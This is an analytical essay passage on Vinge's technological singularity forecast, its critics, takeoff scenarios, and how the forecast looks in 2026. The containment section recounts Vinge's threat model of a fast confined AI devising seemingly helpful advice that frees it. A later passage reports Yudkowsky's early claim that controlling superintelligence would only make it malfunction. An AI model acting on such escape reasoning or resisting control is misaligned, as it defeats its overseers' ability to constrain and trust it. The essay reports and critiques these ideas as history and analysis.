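Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computers, for which he relied on Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec started with the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He wrote in *The Universal Robot* that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second, the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer, to detect edges and motion as quickly as a retina does. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion a second, or ten thousand Cray 2s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled that he had scaled up by the number of neurons and had predicted a $10,000 computer of that power by about 2020 or 2030. The method assumes that the rest of the brain uses its neurons in about the same way as the retina.

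In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer company, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reported that most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away. That put it between 2002 and 2032, nearly the same as Vinge's own range. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

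At one doubling every 18 months, an illustrative rate, computers improve a thousandfold in ten doublings, or about 15 years. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years. The rate itself was uncertain. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, wrote that computing power had once doubled every two years and had lately doubled in as little as twelve months. Counting from 1993, computers would match the brain in these years:

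| Time to double | If computers were 1,000 times too weak | If they were 10 billion times too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2003 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2008 | 2043 |
| 24 months | 2013 | 2059 |

Only three of the six dates fall between 2005 and 2030. The date also depends on which computers one counts. Bostrom put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations a second. That was within a factor of seven of Moravec's figure for the brain, more than twenty years before Moravec expected a $10,000 machine to reach that figure.

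Vinge expected that, even with powerful hardware, developing the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. A weaker computer might be enough if its makers accepted a mind that ran slowly, like the Mailman in *True Names*, but Vinge called this far-fetched.

### What would show that it was not coming

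"Well, maybe it won't happen at all," Vinge wrote, and he named two critics of machine intelligence. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and give sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules can prove, so human thought must involve something that computers can't do.

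Vinge did not answer either objection in detail. He reported that the 1992 workshop had generally agreed that minds could exist outside biology, and he admitted that its title suggested as much. If Searle is right, a machine might understand nothing and still design better machines than any engineer, which is all that Good's mechanism needs. Penrose's argument is more damaging because it limits what a machine can do.

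If either critic was right, or if the brain was ten orders of magnitude ahead, Vinge thought there might never be a singularity. In that case, he wrote, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in 1969, and had said that the development of greater-than-human intelligence would prove him wrong.

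This is the most scientific part of the paper, because readers could check its prediction within about ten years. If hardware leveled off, that would count against Vinge's forecast, but continued improvement would not confirm it, since hardware could improve for decades without producing superhuman intelligence.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent or contain it

Vinge wrote that if the singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He told Orban that suppression would also leave the technology to the military and other elites, and that self-appointed experts would do the planning. The argument that bans would fail is strongest if people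 can do the forbidden work cheaply and in secret. Vinge did not discuss how easily inspectors might find such work, or whether rivals who all feared the same thing might agree to stop.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, also expected superhuman machines and considered them a threat. But he argued that people could physically confine the machines or bind them with rules, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate only a little with masters who thought a million times more slowly. He was sure that, over years of their own time, the captives could come up with advice that seemed helpful and also set them free.

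At that ratio, the prisoner experiences a year every 32 seconds, and a master who spends a day considering an answer gives it about 2,700 years to plan the next one. The comparison assumes that the masters run the machine at full speed and act on advice they can't fully check. Drexler's proposal depends on their being able to refuse to do either. Refusing would make the machine slower and less useful, so Vinge's argument about competition applies here too.

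He applied the same argument to built-in rules, such as the laws that keep Isaac Asimov's fictional robots from harming people. Rules strict enough to be safe, he thought, would produce a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition would favor the more dangerous machine. He offered no evidence that safety must always reduce ability so much, and if it does not, this objection would be much weaker. Still, he found Asimov's dream wonderful. He imagined a willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

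Vinge thought that if nothing worked, things could be "pretty bad". Humanity might die out, but he thought other possibilities were more frightening. Superhuman minds might still want human-level ones as components, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. Others might seem very human but have a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital. Six years later he gave the slaves in *A Deepness in the Sky* much the same condition.

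### Intelligence amplification

Although Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable, he believed that small actions might still influence how it began. That led him to intelligence amplification (IA), the use of computers, networks and interfaces to make people more intelligent without building a separate artificial mind. He wrote that IA was already under way, mostly among people who did not think of their work in those terms, and that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

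Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) would probably be much easier than pure AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, while AI researchers would have to work out what a mind is and then build one. He thought work on networks and interfaces deserved to be taken as seriously as AI research, though he did not want less AI research.

One of his proposals was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but few people had studied how a player might use one to do better than either could alone. He hoped such contests would encourage IA research, as letting computers compete had encouraged AI. In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a match in Spain against Veselin Topalov, each with a computer's help. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner added little, which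 suggests that in some fields IA may be only a stage on the way to AI.

Other projects would connect the brain directly to computers. A link carrying 100 bits a second would be slow, but it could greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose words from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, if surgeons could place a vast number of electrodes precisely. Vinge also suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural circuits while their brains were forming.

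Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He cut those words from the version published in the *Whole Earth Review* as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer, since people would take part in the change, but he concluded that it might only give them more options. An informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This is a guess about motives, and it is somewhat at odds with his earlier warnings about artificial minds. He argued that starting with human beings did not guarantee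 safety, but he did not claim that AI would be safe.

### Strong superhumanity

The prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its masters is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-level mind running at high speed. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. He could not say exactly what it would be like, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only speed.

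To show how strange the stronger form would be, he imagined a good outcome in which humans became their own successors, anyone who preferred not to change was treated kindly, and people could live as long as the universe lasted. But after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape, while one that kept growing might eventually have little in common with the person it had been.

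Vinge discussed the same problem with Kelly, comparing a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub of water blue, but the color fades as the volume of water grows over millions of years. He said that someone a million times greater than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilized egg you came from, and that this began to sound like death again. Kelly said it sounded like birth, and Vinge replied, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly."

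Strongly superhuman minds would also exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. Vinge saw that this could be a happy dream, in which people truly know one another, but that it also looked a lot like his worst case. He did not choose between the two, writing that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. His account of how post-human minds would probably think and communicate is hard to reconcile with his claim that their world is unknowable. His point about good and evil is also little comfort to anyone whom such minds might kill or enslave, since people can judge that harm without understanding the minds that cause it.

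Vinge thought some kind of ethics would survive. He recalled a rule of Good's from the 1960s, whose source he could no longer find: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He thought that if humans could follow it, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness was in this universe. He admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule.

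## Critics, revisions and the forecast today

### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist at Berkeley, complained that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he asked 34 people, himself included, to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did; I. J. Good, Moravec, Minsky, Drexler and Stent were among those who did not. Vinge answered each commenter, and from September 6 to 20 they debated the idea with anyone who joined in on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life.

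Most of these commentators accepted that a machine could someday think as well as a person, which Vinge's audiences had often doubted. They objected to his unknowability claim, the conjecture that humans cannot understand or predict a world run by superhuman minds. He had put it in its strongest form to Kelly in 1995, in a remark now in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database: "things are completely unknowable beyond that point."

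### Bostrom and Hanson on "unknowable"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that technological progress would become extremely fast, which Bostrom called Verticality; that superintelligence would exist; and that nobody could predict what came afterward. Each could be true without the others. If the first two came true and the third did not, it would be unclear whether a singularity had happened or Vinge had been wrong about what it was. In an online discussion a year earlier, Bostrom had noted that if the singularity is the point beyond which prediction is meaningless, it never happens for anyone who manages to predict something useful about what comes after it.

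He took unpredictability to mean that nothing could be known about the future beyond the singularity. His main worry was that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer toward a good outcome, since they could not foresee the effects of anything they did.

Bostrom believed that some things were predictable. Superintelligent beings would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several of them competed, economics would explain part of their behavior. Most importantly, people would build the first superintelligence or become it, so they could influence its values, which would largely determine what the world became. A superintelligence might want to turn the universe into park benches, but only if someone built it that way, on purpose or by mistake. In 1998 Bostrom mostly took for granted that builders would know how to give a machine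 the values they intended, and his argument depends on that assumption.

In his replies, Vinge agreed that the singularity was only one possible scenario, though he thought it was one of the more likely ones. He called Verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence, which meant it was no longer part of the definition.

Hanson objected to the word "unknowable". He wrote that it had become "a mental block" that kept many smart people from thinking past a certain point, and that some of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. He also rejected Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas humans have general language and can work in groups to manage systems too complicated for any one member. Hanson saw no reason why someone could not explain a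 new kind of mind to humans.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had begun to find a more moderate picture plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while the rest worked outside its awareness, as most of a human mind does. Such a creature would be much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that, in a slow transition, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

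Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also agreed with the commentator Peter McCluskey that "singularity" wrongly suggested that something would become infinite.

On September 7, Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to the new wording. It is also hard to test, because the claim rests on the word "qualitatively" and Vinge gave no way to measure that. Electronics would already have been less understandable to an engineer of 1700 than a better steam pump. Vinge also did not always keep to the milder version. In 2007 he told an audience that events after the singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

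### Max More and the question of speed

Max More, a philosopher and a leader of the Extropian movement, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that speeding up a human-level machine would give what Vinge called weak superhumanity, but a different kind of mind would require better ideas about what intelligence is. More pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise it. Faster thinkers would still have to wait for experimental results.

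More also thought the world would absorb even a sudden superintelligence gradually, because the superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

In responding to More about speed, Vinge pointed to his answer to Bostrom, which repeated his 1993 argument that faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and gave two counterexamples. Growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster but growth barely changed.

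Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still have supplied too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. Once they supplied most of it, their growth would set the pace. Hanson answered that this might give a doubling every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney's threshold does answer the second counterexample, but it also means that no one can use evidence from before the threshold to predict how fast things will go after it.

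In his earlier reply to More, Vinge had also discussed the possibility that even human-level machines might never arrive, which the commentators had mostly ignored. He asked readers to imagine an essayist of 2050 explaining why the failure had been obvious all along. The explanation might be what he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a tenfold improvement in hardware added one unit of effectiveness, a thousandfold improvement would add only three, and exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear growth in what computers could do. Vinge said he was not claiming that this was true and admitted that "effectiveness" had no definition.

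### Hard and soft takeoff

On September 16 Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge that divided the future into three cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. If he were betting, which he called "really foolish", he would rank the possibilities this way, from most to least probable:

1. A very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small linked processors.
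2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that people and their machines together are becoming a single organism.

He gave no probabilities. The first two entries are almost opposites, so he seems to have thought the outcome depended on whether people could master complex software. His four possibilities do not include a single artificial mind in a laboratory, although he wrote in the same message that AI had a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". He expected Metaman to be gentle. At a talk he gave in 1982, someone in the audience told him that this version had happened centuries earlier.

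Half an hour after forwarding the message, Hanson gave up. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote. He had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's concept, but he complained that it now seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes. It did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing, which Vinge would not defend in detail. The complaint was largely fair. Vinge had retreated to two modest points, which made his position easier to accept but left its most alarming part, the speed, supported only by an analogy.

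Vinge thought the speed of the change would largely decide whether people could survive it. He told More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one". In answering Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist, he described the worst case, which he wrote "might be a real extinction event". Two states have military programs to build a superhuman mind, and both believe that whoever succeeds first wins for good. Each spies on the other with ever better technology, until the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take very big chances.

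In his September 2005 talk, Vinge defined the terms more closely. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, like an avalanche. He could imagine an arms race, an innocent experiment or even a marketing coup setting one off. He suggested intelligence amplification to help researchers keep up with events. It might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thought and control. He thought secret military research was impossible to ban, so he wanted governments to encourage public research and spread its benefits widely.

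### Futures without a singularity

Vinge distrusted single grand predictions, including his own. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), written for a conference of computer systems specialists, sketched four scenarios and the symptoms that would indicate each. One was the singularity. In another, all the world's computers fail at once because almost every machine depends on the same semiconductor technology. He proposed encouraging hobbyists who build things without that technology. In a third, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere, an idea he put into *Rainbows End*.

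The fourth, "Legacy Software Forever", developed Murphy's Counterpoint. Vinge expanded it in a lecture to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that promotes thinking in spans of ten thousand years. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called the early part of this future the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, ever larger software projects collapse, so nobody can use better hardware and manufacturers stop improving it. Research that needs new computers also stalls. Vinge imagined that by 2040 elderly nerds would be wandering around their retirement homes asking where the singularity went.

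If humanity survived that century, Vinge saw three ways things might go over the following tens of thousands of years:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War policy of deterring attack by threatening annihilation, and one bad afternoon ends civilization.
- In "The Golden Age", education and communication bring out people's good sense, and the population settles at around three billion, a figure from the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a summary of the lecture.
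- In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly falls and recovers, and archaeologists who can dig up old software become heroes.

He feared that the third was much more plausible than the second.

All three led him to recommend self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. Nobody knows how dangerous nuclear deterrence is or how quickly civilization could recover from a disaster, because humanity has only one history to learn from. Medical researchers learn which habits kill by following thousands of people for decades, and settlements could provide a similar range of experience over many centuries. Some would also survive a disaster on Earth. The obstacle was the cost of reaching orbit, which Vinge said had stayed at $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram since about 1980. He wanted a tenfold reduction before any major program to send people into space. He also conceded that anyone who can launch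 cargo cheaply is close to having a weapon of mass destruction.

Vinge still called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". The Long Now Foundation's summary omits "non-catastrophic", which makes him sound more confident than he was. He ranked the singularity only against other futures that people might survive, and he thought there were many they might not survive. He answered "About four hours" when asked how long machines might be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it as a backup.

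### Influence on AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, at 18 the youngest of the 1998 commentators, wrote that when he read *True Names* he "learned how I would be spending the rest of my life". He then declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He argued that superintelligent minds would work out what was truly good, and that trying to control them would only make them malfunction. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but distrusted the feeling. He replied that many successful ideologies had claimed to be both good and inevitable, whether or not they were true.

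*True Names* drew Yudkowsky into the subject, and in 2000 he co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to bring about the singularity. He later reversed his view, arguing that a superintelligence would not become good by itself and would probably kill everyone unless its makers first solved the problem of its goals.

MIRI also borrowed Vinge's name for a technical problem. Its *New report* (2015) announced "Vingean Reflection", a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving AI should reason about its future versions. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. Similarly, a chess beginner teamed with a grandmaster can confidently predict a win but not the grandmaster's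 moves, since a beginner who could predict them would play just as well. Bostrom had made much the same point against Vinge when he argued that knowing a mind's values helps a lot in predicting where it will end up.

Formal logic makes this kind of trust difficult. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that reasons from the same axioms. To approve the successor in advance, it would like to prove that everything the successor proves is true. But according to a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can already prove P. An agent that could prove that statement for every P, including "0 = 1", could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and its reasoning would be worthless. The agent could safely trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be weaker than the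 one before.

An agent that trusts its later self without proof can fail differently. If it must press a button at some point, it may leave the task to its later self, which reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant say that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome. Today's language models do not choose actions by proving theorems about themselves, so the work applies to them only loosely. Researchers still cite it, for example in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a paper on the theoretical limits of systems that modify themselves.

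### The forecast in late 2026

The thirty-year period in Vinge's 1993 paper ended in March 2023 without superhuman intelligence. In the abstract, however, he predicted only that "the technological means" to create it would exist by then. He may have been right, since the methods behind today's models were already in use, but nobody can know whether those methods are sufficient until someone succeeds with them. His range for its arrival, 2005 to 2030, is a better test and has about four years left.

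Vinge's best prediction was about how programmers would build software. In his 1998 reply to More, he said that if they went on engineering it step by step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years (2008 to 2013) the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. In 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modeled on brain cells, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

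Developers now make the most capable AI models in roughly two stages. In the first, called pretraining, computers tune billions of adjustable numbers in a network until it is good at predicting text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, and further tuning makes successful behavior more likely. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. In his USENIX talk, Vinge listed "training/teaching" among the possible futures of programming, along with evolution and embryology, and that term describes current practice well.

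Vinge described in advance what each outcome would look like, and the software world has moved away from his Age of Failed Dreams. Companies that train models want more advanced hardware, not less. This shift does not prove that superhuman intelligence will follow, since trained systems could reach a limit of their own. Vinge did not invent the idea of neural networks, which were decades old when he wrote. Software engineering has not ended, and engineers still write the programs that do the training. Models also produce large amounts of ordinary code.

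Another symptom Vinge gave in his reply to Sandberg was that a shortage of scientists and engineers would no longer hold back the best research groups. There is now some evidence on this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

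The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. One doubling is weak support for that, because it fits both the start of Vinge's runaway and Hanson's view that a gain in intelligence gives a one-time boost. To tell the two apart, METR would have to find the pace doubling again after a shorter interval.

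Vinge forecast a mind that surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative respect, which is more than faster progress on well-defined tasks. Lorica cautions that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex real-world work.

Forecasters disagree about what the next four years will bring. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). The median forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and practiced forecasters, is 2050 (Lee, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, 2026). LEAP's demanding definition requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

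The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, and forecasters like its members have recently been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Experts had expected too little progress, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, had expected even less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected in six months typically took between six and 18. If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast, which looks much further ahead, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and 2035.

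Hassabis is forecasting a machine that matches people, whereas Vinge forecast minds that surpass them, so Vinge could still be wrong even if human-level AI arrives at the early end of that range. If it arrives in 2028, about two years of Vinge's window would remain for AI to go from matching people to surpassing them, which More expected to take years, decades or even centuries.
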